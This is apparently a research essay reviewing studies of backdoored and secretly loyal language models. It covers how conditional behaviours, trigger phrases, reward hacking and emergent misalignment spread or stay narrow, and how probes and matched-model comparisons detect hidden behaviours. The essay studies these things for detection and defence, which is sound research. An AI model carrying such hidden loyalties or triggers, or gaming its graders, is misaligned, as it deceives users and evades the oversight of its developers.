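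At that stage, however, the model had not fully learned to produce the sentence only in response to the phrase. The share of other inputs that also produced it rose to a peak of 21 per cent at around 1,000 examples, then fell to 1 per cent by 16,000. Someone who stopped training as soon as the response to the phrase was perfect would have had a model that often produced the sentence without the phrase, and would have noticed only by testing other inputs.

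The loyalty to A took about 60,000 conversations and reached only 70 to 77 per cent. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, since the fine-tuning method was the same in both cases. Complexity may well be part of the explanation, but the two tasks differ in several other ways:

- The control's condition is an exact string of words, while the loyalty's condition is a meaning that the model has to infer from several turns of conversation.
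- A sentence of affection for a politician conflicts with little in the model's earlier training. Encouraging an extremist conflicts with its training to refuse.
- The loyalty's training data contained many contrast examples that closely resembled the proper cases, which makes the condition harder to learn.
- A program can recognise a fixed sentence exactly, whereas a judge has to decide whether a varied reply amounts to encouragement.

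The model without contrast examples had a rate of only 77 per cent, so those examples can't explain most of the gap in reliability. The other differences remain possible explanations. A researcher could separate the effect of the condition from that of the behaviour by training two more models, one that gives the fixed sentence when the loyalty's condition holds and one that gives the complex response after the fixed phrase.

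It is also unclear how much longer the loyalty took to learn than the control. Lamerton and Roger tracked the control throughout its training but report the loyalty only at the end, so it might have reached 70 per cent early and stayed there. A learning curve would settle this. If it showed errors for each politician separately, it would also show whether the loyalty began as a preference for A's whole political camp and narrowed later, as the control's condition did.

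The control is also a limited guide to binding for a more basic reason, which is that its condition is a phrase unrelated to A, and A appears only in the sentence the model learned to produce. The model could learn the task perfectly without recognising A in a conversation or working out whether A stood to benefit.

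## When behaviour trained in one context spreads to others

Lamerton and Roger needed contrast examples to limit the trained behaviour to politician A. Behaviours trained to appear under other conditions, such as a personality setting or a date, also appear outside those conditions, and researchers have studied this spread in many more models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in a commercial product, ChatGPT. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the user's first message). During reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, the scoring of Nerdy answers happened to favour those that mentioned goblins and other creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses contained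 nearly 80 times as many mentions on average as other responses. Yet during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Some of the spread may have been indirect, because model-generated answers that mentioned goblins went into later training data.

### Measuring how far a behaviour spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which behaviours would stay in the context where a model learned them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, or reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Each fine-tuned model learned its behaviour under one of 15 system prompts, such as those for a generic helpful assistant, a journalist or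 an angel. They trained one model for each combination, 120 in all.

The researchers then tested each model under its own system prompt and under the others, leaving out any that explicitly asked for the behaviour. They defined

narrowness = rate in the training context − average rate in the other contexts.

A model that mentions goblins in 60 per cent of answers under its training prompt and 10 per cent elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 points. A low score can mean either that the behaviour spread everywhere or that the model hardly learned it, so the two rates matter too.

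Their other measure, persona distance, is how far a context is from the model's "default persona", the ordinary helpful assistant, before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the original model under each system prompt and averaged the hidden states at the last input token. They did the same with no system prompt to get a vector for the default persona. They then calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors at each layer in a middle band and averaged the results.

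Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that the default persona influences behaviour in every context. If so, fine-tuning in a context close to the default would change something that all contexts share, while fine-tuning in a distant one would change something local. An early experiment suggested the idea. After they trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests with no system prompt, it accepted all of them, whereas the original model had accepted none. Even with a system prompt telling it to refuse, the trained model accepted 26.2 per cent.

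As predicted, contexts further from the default produced narrower behaviour. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance to rank contexts, but not to forecast how far a particular behaviour will spread.

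To locate the behaviours, the researchers ran the fine-tuned models but replaced some of the hidden states at one layer with those of the original model reading the same text. Narrow behaviours weakened most when the replaced states were at the context's own tokens, and broad behaviours when they were at a short standard sequence that comes just before every answer, whatever the context. In a model that had learned reward hacking as a "helpful assistant", replacing the states at that sequence in one layer reduced the rate of hacking from 72 to 46 per cent. This fits the hypothesis, but the shared tokens might carry only a general readiness to show the behaviour, rather than anything as rich as a persona.

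### Moving a context closer to the default

Contexts differ in many ways besides their distance from the default, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance. In one experiment, they first trained a model with no system prompt, then continued training under a different prompt. When both stages taught the goblin habit, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8.

| Goblin training | Rate in the second-stage context | Average rate in other contexts |
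|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of this fall is unsurprising, because the first stage had already spread goblins to the other contexts. But the second stage added another 22 points in those contexts, whereas the same training on a fresh model produced almost no goblins outside the training context. The result also held, less strongly, when the two stages taught different behaviours. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4.

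In a more direct experiment, the researchers trained the model under a "playful mentor" system prompt to reproduce the responses it would give to web texts with no system prompt. This brought the mentor context much closer to the default. When they then taught reward hacking in that context, the behaviour's narrowness was about zero instead of 18.5. For goblins, narrowness dropped only from 61.9 to 51.3. In a control, they moved two unrelated personas closer to each other, which hardly changed the mentor's distance from the default, yet one behaviour still became broader and another narrower. Extra training of any kind evidently has some effect, although the largest drops in narrowness came from moving the context towards the default.

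If behaviours spread by changing the model's default behaviour, keeping that default fixed should limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a grader that the model could fool. Ordinary training led to reward hacking on 42 to 55 per cent of problems, including 54 per cent under a prompt that forbade it. When they added a penalty for changing how the model responds without a system prompt, reward hacking fell to at most 0.2 per cent under all four prompts they tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44 per cent, compared with 45 per cent after ordinary training and 38 per cent for the original model.

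In this experiment, the penalty suppressed reward hacking everywhere, even in the training context, instead of confining it there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced the hack, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model produces.

### Dates, codes and numbers as conditions

A persona gives a model a lot of information to use, but many conditions are arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, with one arbitrary statement in the system prompt of every example. They then asked the model about other subjects. Harmful answers would be a sign of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harm makes a model harmful more generally.

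| Condition | Harmful answers with the condition | Harmful answers in other contexts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit string | 57.1% | 48.8% | 8.2 |
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 11.4 |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 20.5 |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 39.3 |

The average narrowness was 19.9, so ordinary fine-tuning tied the behaviour only weakly to its condition. Every training example contained the condition, and nothing taught the model to behave differently without it.

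Even these figures may overstate how closely the models tied the behaviour to its training context. The other contexts were a blank system prompt, a generic one and three personas, and none contained a different date or number. The model trained with a date could have learned to respond to any date. Testing it with another date would be equivalent to swapping the principal.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, obtained much narrower behaviour without any ordinary examples. Saxena trained three models only on bad medical advice and included in every training prompt an instruction to put the answer between two tags. On general questions, 12.2 to 22.8 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned with the instruction, and at most 1 per cent without it.

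Subject matter seems to be part of the explanation. Saxena's Llama 3.1 8B, trained on harmful financial advice, gave misaligned answers 21.25 per cent of the time with the instruction and 13.75 per cent without it. This 7.5-point gap is close to the one Zhao and colleagues found for a digit string in the same model. Saxena suggests that harmful financial advice is hard to contain because so much general knowledge involves financial ideas.

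The condition also differs from a date because it changes the answer. Saxena's harmful training answers all began with a tag, so a model could learn to give bad advice once it had written the tag. Saxena argues instead that the models respond to the instruction's meaning, because they still gave misaligned answers when it was reworded, though the rate fell from 21.8 per cent to between 10 and 11 per cent. But both rewordings named the same tags. In a second experiment, the instruction was to begin the answer with a phrase about a duck, and every variation still mentioned a duck. The repeated words could explain these results just as well as the shared meaning could.

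### The broad behaviour comes first

*Conditional misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning has two effects, a broad shift in behaviour and a shift tied to features of the training data. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, 20 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks. The paper cites Soligo and colleagues (2026) as evidence that the broad shift is the default. They also found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions in the hidden states.

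Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can remove most of the general shift but leave the conditional one. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 90 per cent insecure code and only 10 per cent ordinary conversation, it gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code.

In another experiment, models learned from recipes that included a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish, so the harmless examples closely resembled the harmful ones. When 20 per cent of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three general questions. When the researchers set the same questions in the context of a fishing trip, a seafood dinner or the maritime industry, between 1.4 and 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Training on poisonous fish recipes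 had led the model to give other kinds of bad answers in other contexts related to the sea.

A trained behaviour can also depend on an instruction's wording rather than its meaning. In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler, a persona that models can pick up from biographical facts, while instructing it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, the same instruction brought the persona back almost every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back in a substantial share of answers, although that share varied widely between training runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a related finding that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits conditional on the prompt's features.

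Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that personas explain any of this. Using only the original model's hidden states, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less harmful the further away the prompt was, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer for each combination, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. The original models showed no consistent pattern of this kind when they were told to be evil instead of being fine-tuned. The same content also produced about half as much misalignment, on average, when the training data presented it as code instead of as advice.

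These findings conflict less with Zhao and colleagues' than the disagreement about personas suggests. If most contexts lie around the default, a training context near the default is also near most of the others. A behaviour trained there would then spread widely through similarity alone, without a shared persona. Researchers could test this by checking whether a training context's distance from the default or its average distance from the test contexts better predicts how narrowly the behaviour spreads.

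### One word out of a whole phrase

A behaviour can also depend on much less of the condition than its trainer expected. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned small models to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. In the training data, some malicious prompts were labelled "harmless" and preceded by a phrase citing a numbered section of an RFC, one of the documents that set technical standards for the internet. Lelle expected the models to learn a general pattern, so that citing a section of any technical authority would have the same effect, and tested this with 42 different openings in ten categories.

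| Opening | Malicious prompts that Qwen 2.5 1.5B called harmless |
|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 96% |
| Other RFCs, without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical authorities, with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |

The model had learned to respond to the name "RFC", which is narrower than the structure Lelle had in mind but broader than the exact phrase. This breadth developed with training. In a version trained on fewer altered examples, the trained phrase worked 53 per cent of the time and other RFC citations only 26 per cent.

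Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, instead responded to the phrase's first word, a common preposition, in the two training runs where it learned the behaviour reliably. Openings that began with the same letters triggered the behaviour 84 to 90 per cent of the time, while other openings did so 6 to 10 per cent of the time. Even a meaningless string of rare words triggered it, because the first word began with the same token. With a different trigger phrase, the Qwen model needed several of the phrase's words together and did not respond to any other category of opening.

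Lelle's training data included many ordinary examples without the phrase, so training pushed the models to depend on some part of it. But no example cited a different authority or used the preposition for an ordinary purpose, so the data did not determine which part mattered. Texts that always begin "Councillor Ruiz proposes" would create the same ambiguity. One model might depend on "Ruiz" and another on "Councillor", so a test result for one might not hold for the other.

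### How a behaviour can spread too far and still depend on one word

The linear readout from the tensor-product illustration can produce both results. Suppose an ordinary prompt puts the model in a state *s*, a vector of length 1. The condition adds a vector *m* of length ε at right angles to *s*, so the state becomes *s* + *m*. If every training example contains the condition and the readout starts at zero, training makes the readout proportional to *s* + *m*. When the score with the condition is 1, the score without it is

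1 / (1 + ε²).

When a condition barely changes the state (ε = 0.3), the score without the condition is still 0.92, so the behaviour appears almost everywhere. With ε = 3, that score drops to only 0.1.

If training also includes ordinary examples without the condition, with a target score of 0, the readout loses its *s* part and becomes *m*/ε², so the behaviour depends only on the condition. But the condition may have several parts. If *m* consists of 3 units of a vector for one word and 1 unit of a vector for the phrase's structure, again at right angles, a text with only the word scores 9/10 and one with only the structure scores 1/10.

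In both cases the readout relies on the strongest feature in the hidden states of the training examples, unless other examples discourage this. If all prompts share that feature, the behaviour spreads. If ordinary examples rule it out, the next strongest feature may be a single word. A behaviour that depends on one word can still spread very widely, as the preposition shows.

This illustration is as simplified as the earlier one, but it fits the contrast between two results. Zhao and colleagues used arbitrary conditions with no ordinary examples, and the behaviour spread widely. Lelle used a phrase with many ordinary examples, and the trigger shrank to a single word. Saxena's medical result fits only if the instruction about tags changes the model's state a great deal, which Saxena did not measure.

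### What this predicts for principals

These contexts were personas, dates, codes, formats and citations, not principals, and most of them appeared in a fixed place before the user's question. A principal is someone the text is about, and may appear anywhere in it. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to contexts that a document or conversation only implies.

If they do extend, it will be harder to confine a behaviour to a principal whose mention barely changes the model's state. None of the experiments above tests this prediction. Contrast examples should help, but in the illustration they make the readout 1/ε long, and a longer readout makes the behaviour more sensitive to noise. For a faint principal with ε = 0.3, the length is about 3.3.

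A researcher could test the prediction with invented councillors, some described in detail in the prompts and others only named. The researcher would first measure how much each councillor's presence changes the original model's hidden state just before it answers, then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each councillor, using the same number of examples, and compare how often the praise appears when that councillor is absent.

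A large change in the state would not guarantee principal selectivity, because Ruiz and Chen might both change it a lot in nearly the same direction. The test must therefore measure two distances, one between texts with and without Ruiz and one between texts about Ruiz and texts about Chen.

The closest evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with a system prompt that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt, after which the behaviour mostly disappears. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful advice in this way. Qwen 2.5 7B then gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the training prompt. The researchers tried many other prompts and compared two ways of predicting which would bring the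 behaviour back.

| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation with hidden-state similarity | Rank correlation with similarity of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The behaviour's spread to a new prompt depended most on whether the prompt put the model in a hidden state like the one it had trained in, even if the wording was quite different. A behaviour tied to Ruiz may therefore be most likely to spread to the councillors whom the model represents most like Ruiz, who need not have similar names or belong to the same party. But the researchers measured similarity after fine-tuning, which may itself have made the hidden states more alike, and they did not test whether altering those states changed the behaviour.

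At the other extreme, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties the unwanted behaviour to a newly created token. None of the 1,040 written system prompts tried on one model produced an internal state like the token's. On a test of reward hacking, the behaviour leaked less than with other kinds of inoculation prompting, but more than with a different method, GRAFT. A behaviour tied to a politician's name starts without this isolation, because the model has already read the name in many texts, close to the names of colleagues and rivals.

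## What hidden states show when only part of the condition holds

A fine-tuned model may respond internally when only half of the condition holds, even if it never shows its trained behaviour at the wrong time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports signs of this in models whose behaviour requires two features together. One of them, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, replies with a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Neither the subject nor the obsessive tone is meant to trigger the quotation alone. The training data contained about as many contrast examples as examples of the behaviour. In the researchers' test, the model produced a quotation every time it should have and never when it should not.

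### Comparing the model with a matched copy

To look inside such a model without knowing its trigger, the researchers build a copy that lacks the hidden behaviour:

1. They start from a public model that they assume has no backdoor. For the models they trained themselves, this is the original Qwen 2.5 7B.
2. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on several thousand ordinary conversations.
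3. They give both models new prompts and measure the distance between their hidden states at the last token. The distance at each layer is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and they add up the layers.

Ordinary conversations hardly ever meet the trigger condition, so the copy learns the harmless side effects of the suspect's fine-tuning but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. A large distance therefore means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn.

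Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts without knowing about any backdoor, although the researchers specified a few subjects close to the triggers. The researchers gave each group a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its distance exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. A z-score of 6 means a distance about 2.4 times that average. Prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession scored 6.09, and prompts expressing obsession with a fictional series in general scored 5.01.

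The result for the subject is more secure than the result for the tone. Elsewhere in the paper, the subject's z-score is 6.06 or 6.16, while the tone's is 2.74 or 3.01. If the scores of all 518 groups followed a bell curve, one or two would exceed 2.74 by chance.

The researchers also tested new examples of the whole condition and new contrast examples for each of the four models they had trained.

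| Trained condition | z when the whole condition holds | z for contrast examples |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| User claims a federal job and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| User is in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| User makes openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |

Contrast examples produced hidden states clearly different from those of ordinary prompts only in the two models whose condition combines separate features. In the other two models, where the condition is more a matter of degree, the hidden states were almost like those of ordinary prompts. So this kind of training does not always produce a partial internal response.

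The two combined conditions also differ from each other. In the federal model, z was 3.14 for prompts about education policy and 3.01 for prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. If each half of a condition shifts the hidden state in its own direction, small cosine distances roughly add. The two scores total 6.15, close to the 7.0 for the whole condition, so this model seems to respond to the combination only slightly more than the sum of its responses to the parts. The comparison is rough because the researchers picked these groups after seeing the scores, and a civil rights lawyer need not have a federal job.

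In the Harry Potter model, the parts of the condition add up to about 11 and the whole reaches 204, so something in the model responds to the combination itself. Some of the jump may come from the answer rather than from recognising the condition, because at the last token of the prompt the model is already preparing the first word of its reply, which here is part of a quotation.

### A sum beneath a switch

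These results would make sense if the model adds up evidence and changes its output only when the total is high enough. Suppose the subject of Harry Potter contributes 0.6, an obsessive tone contributes another 0.6, and the quotation appears when the total is above 1. Either feature alone gives an ordinary answer, while the two together reach 1.2 and produce the quotation. The output is all-or-nothing even though the model has a graded association with each feature. Contrast examples need not remove these associations, because a total of 0.6 already produces the right answer and leaves little to correct.

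Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they traced the mechanism of a backdoor in detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Their 8-billion-parameter model switches from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. The phrase worked 98.9 per cent of the time in its original order, at least 96 per cent of the time in four of the five other orders, and 69.8 per cent of the time when fully reversed. Scrambling the pieces of the words mostly destroyed the effect. They infer that the model first recognises each word and then adds the results at the last token. This would explain why word order hardly matters, though removing one word at a time would test it more directly.

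If the Ruiz model worked like this, with 0.6 from Ruiz's name and 0.6 from a budget, it would pass a test that left out either one. It would still praise a budget that Ruiz opposed, as would any model that checks only whether both are present. It would also praise a budget from any councillor similar enough to Ruiz to contribute 0.5. A tester who tried only dissimilar councillors would miss this and measure perfect principal selectivity.

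### What else could make these prompts stand out

The distance between two models has no sign, so it can show that the suspect model processes a prompt unusually, but not whether the prompt moves the model towards the trained behaviour or away from it.

Training on a subject could by itself produce a large distance. The suspect model trained on hundreds of prompts close to Harry Potter, while the copy saw mostly unrelated conversations. The researchers acknowledge this problem for another model, which was trained almost entirely on coding tasks and learned to cheat on them. They did check that each backdoor's related prompts stood out mainly in the model with that backdoor, so prompts about Harry Potter are not unusual for every model. But that check can't distinguish the effect of the backdoor from the effect of training on the subject. A better control would be a model trained on the same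 Harry Potter prompts with only ordinary answers.

Another possibility is that the distance reflects how the model tells the cases apart. To answer a calm question about Harry Potter normally, the model may first recognise the subject and then check the tone. This check would make the prompt stand out even if the model clearly determined that the condition wasn't met. The researchers think the score mainly reflects the process that decides whether a prompt meets the condition.

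The order of events in training fits this explanation quite well. Prompts close to the trigger began to stand out in the hidden states within a few dozen training steps, while the model still often produced quotations at the wrong time. They stood out more as the behaviour became more exact, whereas a response that was only left over from an early, loose association should have shrunk.

Parts of a model can also detect a trigger without influencing the model's behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden states of the language-switching model into many separate features. One feature, taken from the output of the attention heads in a middle layer, perfectly distinguished prompts with the French trigger from those without it. But strengthening it produced French in only 1 per cent of prompts without the trigger, and removing the features selected with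 it did not stop the switch. Removing a set of features from the full hidden state at the same layer had far more effect, cutting the share of French responses from 82 to 3 per cent.

A similar intervention could show what the partial response to Harry Potter means. A researcher could take a calm prompt about the books, find the difference between the suspect's hidden state and the copy's, and gradually amplify it. If quotations began to appear, the prompt was probably partway to the threshold. If amplification only made the ordinary answer worse, the difference more likely came from the subject matter or the check.

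None of these four conditions varies the principal's role. For the Ruiz model, the most useful comparison would be between texts where Ruiz proposes a budget and texts where Ruiz opposes one. If both kinds stood out equally in the hidden states but only the first produced praise, the model would have an identity association in its hidden states and something closer to a role-filler condition in its output.

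### Liking a principal or serving its interests

One question in Forethought's research agenda is whether interpretability methods can detect that a model gives some entity a "special action-guiding status". Such a status is hard to distinguish from the model merely knowing a lot about the entity or describing it warmly. Two projects from mid-2026 looked for such differences in models trained to be secretly loyal. Both came out of short research events and used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so their results are preliminary.

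The developer 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, trained models to favour invented principals and compared each with a control model. The training data for the two were identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers, which favoured the principal in one case and were neutral in the other. Both models then chose between two options in a series of decisions, and 2vane fitted the equation

y = α + βm + γc.

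Here *y* is how strongly the model prefers the option that favours the principal, calculated from the probabilities it gives the two answers. The variable *m* is how much the principal stands to gain, and *c* is presumably the cost of the choice, since 2vane calls the method the Principal Exchange Rate.

With *c* held at zero, a model with α = 2 and β = 0 prefers Ruiz's option by 2 whether Ruiz would gain nothing or 10 units. A model with α = 0 and β = 0.5 has no preference when Ruiz would gain nothing, but prefers Ruiz's option by 5 when Ruiz would gain 10. The first pattern is a general liking for Ruiz, and the second is what a model with the goal of serving Ruiz's interests should show. Subtracting the control model's coefficients removes any ordinary tendency to prefer options that benefit people.

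The loyal models showed the liking but not the sensitivity to gains, both in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and in SmolLM2 1.7B, which is from another family. This result would be expected from an identity association, and it is evidence against a goal with a replaceable principal, at least in models of this size.

The strength of this evidence depends on details missing from 2vane's summary of the project, including the coefficients and the number of decisions. A β of zero is informative only if the test was precise enough to detect a moderate β. A small model may also fail to work out how much the principal would gain, which a tester could check by asking the model.

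The range of *m* matters too. Suppose a model has learned to favour Ruiz whenever Ruiz is the beneficiary, by the same amount however large the gain. If Ruiz gains something in every test decision, the preference is constant and α will account for all of it. A role-filler condition would then look like general liking. Decisions in which Ruiz's preferred option harms Ruiz would distinguish the two.

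### Ten adapters for five kinds of principal

The other project, xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, looked at more principals. It was made for an Apart Research hackathon on secret loyalties and released ten adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Each adapter makes the model favour one principal's position on a narrow topic without disclosing the loyalty, and each has a matching control.

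All ten adapters had a principal selectivity of 1.0, so none favoured the wrong principal in the tests. Selectivity for the rest of the condition ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The published rates fit if 12 of each adapter's test prompts met its condition, and if this second selectivity is the share of the behaviour's appearances that were correct. The counts below are inferred from those two assumptions.

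| Principal | Appeared when it should (of 12) | Appeared when it should not | Selectivity for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state 1 | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Nation-state 2 | 11 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Nation-state 3 | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Nation-state 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Corporation 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Corporation 2 | 9 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AI company executive | 12 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Political leader | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
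| Ideology 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Ideology 2 | 11 | 5 | 0.69 |

The model loyal to the executive showed the behaviour as often when the condition did not hold as when it did. It was also perfectly selective for its principal, which together suggests an identity association, meaning that the model had learned whom to favour but not when. The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of the models loyal to the two ideologies. By contrast, Lamerton and Roger's politician models were almost perfectly selective for both principal and condition when their training included contrast examples.

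The perfect scores for principals are weaker evidence than they appear. If each adapter also faced 12 prompts about wrong principals, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 24 per cent. Pooling all ten adapters would lower that limit to about 3 per cent. But an average can hide errors on one principal who closely resembles the right one, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's test. The strength of the result therefore depends on whether xero91 tested each loyalty against similar principals, such as a rival executive, or only against very different ones.

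### When a probe for one principal fails on another

2vane trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states, to distinguish a loyal model from its control. The probe separated the two perfectly, even on prompts that did not mention the principal. Because the models' training data differed in only 120 tokens, 2vane attributes the separation to the loyalty. But those tokens could have changed something less specific, such as how readily the model picks a certain kind of answer. Two control models whose training data differ in 120 tokens unrelated to any principal would provide a fairer baseline.

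The direction the probe found for one principal did not work for another. xero91 designed a larger test of the same question, with at least 28 pairs of principals, but the description published with the adapters includes no scores. Even the full results could show little about whether transfer depends on the kind of principal, because only eight of the 45 possible pairs among the ten adapters contain two principals of the same kind, and six of those eight are pairs of nation-states.

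If models store loyalty as a shared role with a changeable filler, a probe for one loyalty might transfer at least partly to another. Suppose loyalty to Ruiz shifts the hidden state by **u** + **r** and loyalty to Okafor shifts it by **u** + **o**, where **u** is common to all loyalties and the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A probe that measures the direction **u** + **r** scores Ruiz's model 2 and Okafor's model 1. Half the usual score could well be enough to detect the second loyalty. If models store each loyalty as a separate association, there is no **u**, and Okafor's model scores zero.

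But a shared role may not leave a common trace. If the model multiplies the role by its filler, as in a tensor product, the probe's score for Okafor's model is proportional to the similarity between the representations of Ruiz and Okafor. For two unrelated principals the score is zero, even though both models use the same role. Detecting the role would then require a readout designed to separate it from its filler. If the probe fails to transfer, that is evidence against a common trace but only weak evidence against a shared role.

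Successful transfer would not prove that the role exists either. Two separate associations could produce transfer if the principals were similar, or if both models had learned the same one-sided style of answering.

A poor probe will transfer badly whatever the models have stored. Perfect separation on the original principal does not rule this out, because many directions may separate a loyal model from its control, and nothing in training favours the one that other loyalties share. Training a single probe on several principals and testing it on an unseen one would favour a shared direction. Another useful test would be to train two models to be loyal to the *same* principal, using different examples. If a probe failed to transfer even between those two, its failure to transfer between principals would not be evidence about roles.

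The language-switching backdoor shows that a probe can miss information a model uses. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell ordinary French from ordinary English. After the trigger phrase, these probes classified the hidden states as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. Disrupting the hidden state at the last token in any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was still there.

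Model size may also matter. Antoun and colleagues compared the features that detect the French trigger with those that detect a similar trigger for German. The 1-billion-parameter model had no shared features in any of the 10 layers they could compare, while the 8-billion-parameter model had some in 13 of 27. Both triggers were Latin-style phrases, so the shared features may detect unusual phrases of that sort rather than anything like a general role. Still, larger models may use shared features where smaller ones use separate ones, and both loyalty projects used only small models.

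## Principals who are never named: biographies and Grok 4

All the texts that trained the fictional model to praise budgets name Ruiz. But training can also tie a behaviour to a person the data never names, or to an office that several people hold in turn. Suppose Ruiz is the council's treasurer. Favourable summaries of Ruiz's budgets would be consistent with a preference for the name, the person, whoever is treasurer, or anyone who matches some description of Ruiz.

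People's loyalties can be ambiguous in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes how, as feudalism declined, subjects dismayed by a corrupt king distinguished loyalty to the kingship from loyalty to him, partly to avoid charges of treason. A lawyer's loyalty to a client likewise rests on a commitment to the profession, so the next client can expect the same treatment.

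The four possibilities come apart only when something changes.

| Behaviour attached to | Ruiz takes the surname Vega | A second Ruiz joins the council | Chen replaces Ruiz as treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Ruiz" | Stops | Extends to the second Ruiz | Stays with Ruiz |
| The person | Continues, if the model knows of the change | Does not extend, if the model can tell them apart | Stays with Ruiz |
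| The office of treasurer | Continues | Does not extend | Moves to Chen, once the model knows |
| A description, such as "the councillor who teaches chemistry" | Continues | Extends only if the second Ruiz fits it | Stays with Ruiz, unless Chen fits it too |

### Ninety facts that fit one man

*Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, such as a liking for Wagner's music. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

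Plenty of people like Wagner, so no single fact identifies Hitler. A simple calculation shows how quickly such facts narrow the field when they are combined. Suppose a model knows of a million people, and each fact is true of half of them, independently of the other facts. The number of people we should expect to fit *n* facts by chance is

1,000,000 / 2ⁿ,

which is about one after 20 facts and one-thousandth after 30. Real facts are not independent, since people who like Wagner are also more likely to speak German, so it would take more of them to single someone out.

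The calculation concerns the data, and fine-tuning might not combine evidence this way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why it might. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, each biographical fact would favour the characters it fits, and all 90 fit Hitler. Building a new character with the same 90 traits would presumably require larger changes to the weights.

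Another experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this account. After they trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A reader's comment on Schneier's post suggests this happens because the pretraining text contains many 19th-century writers but no one who uses 19th-century bird names and otherwise writes like a modern person.

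In the Hitler experiment, the model inferred a person from descriptions of him. Models often fail to do this with facts they learned only in fine-tuning. But this model must have read about Hitler in a vast number of texts, and it didn't have to recall his name to answer as he would.

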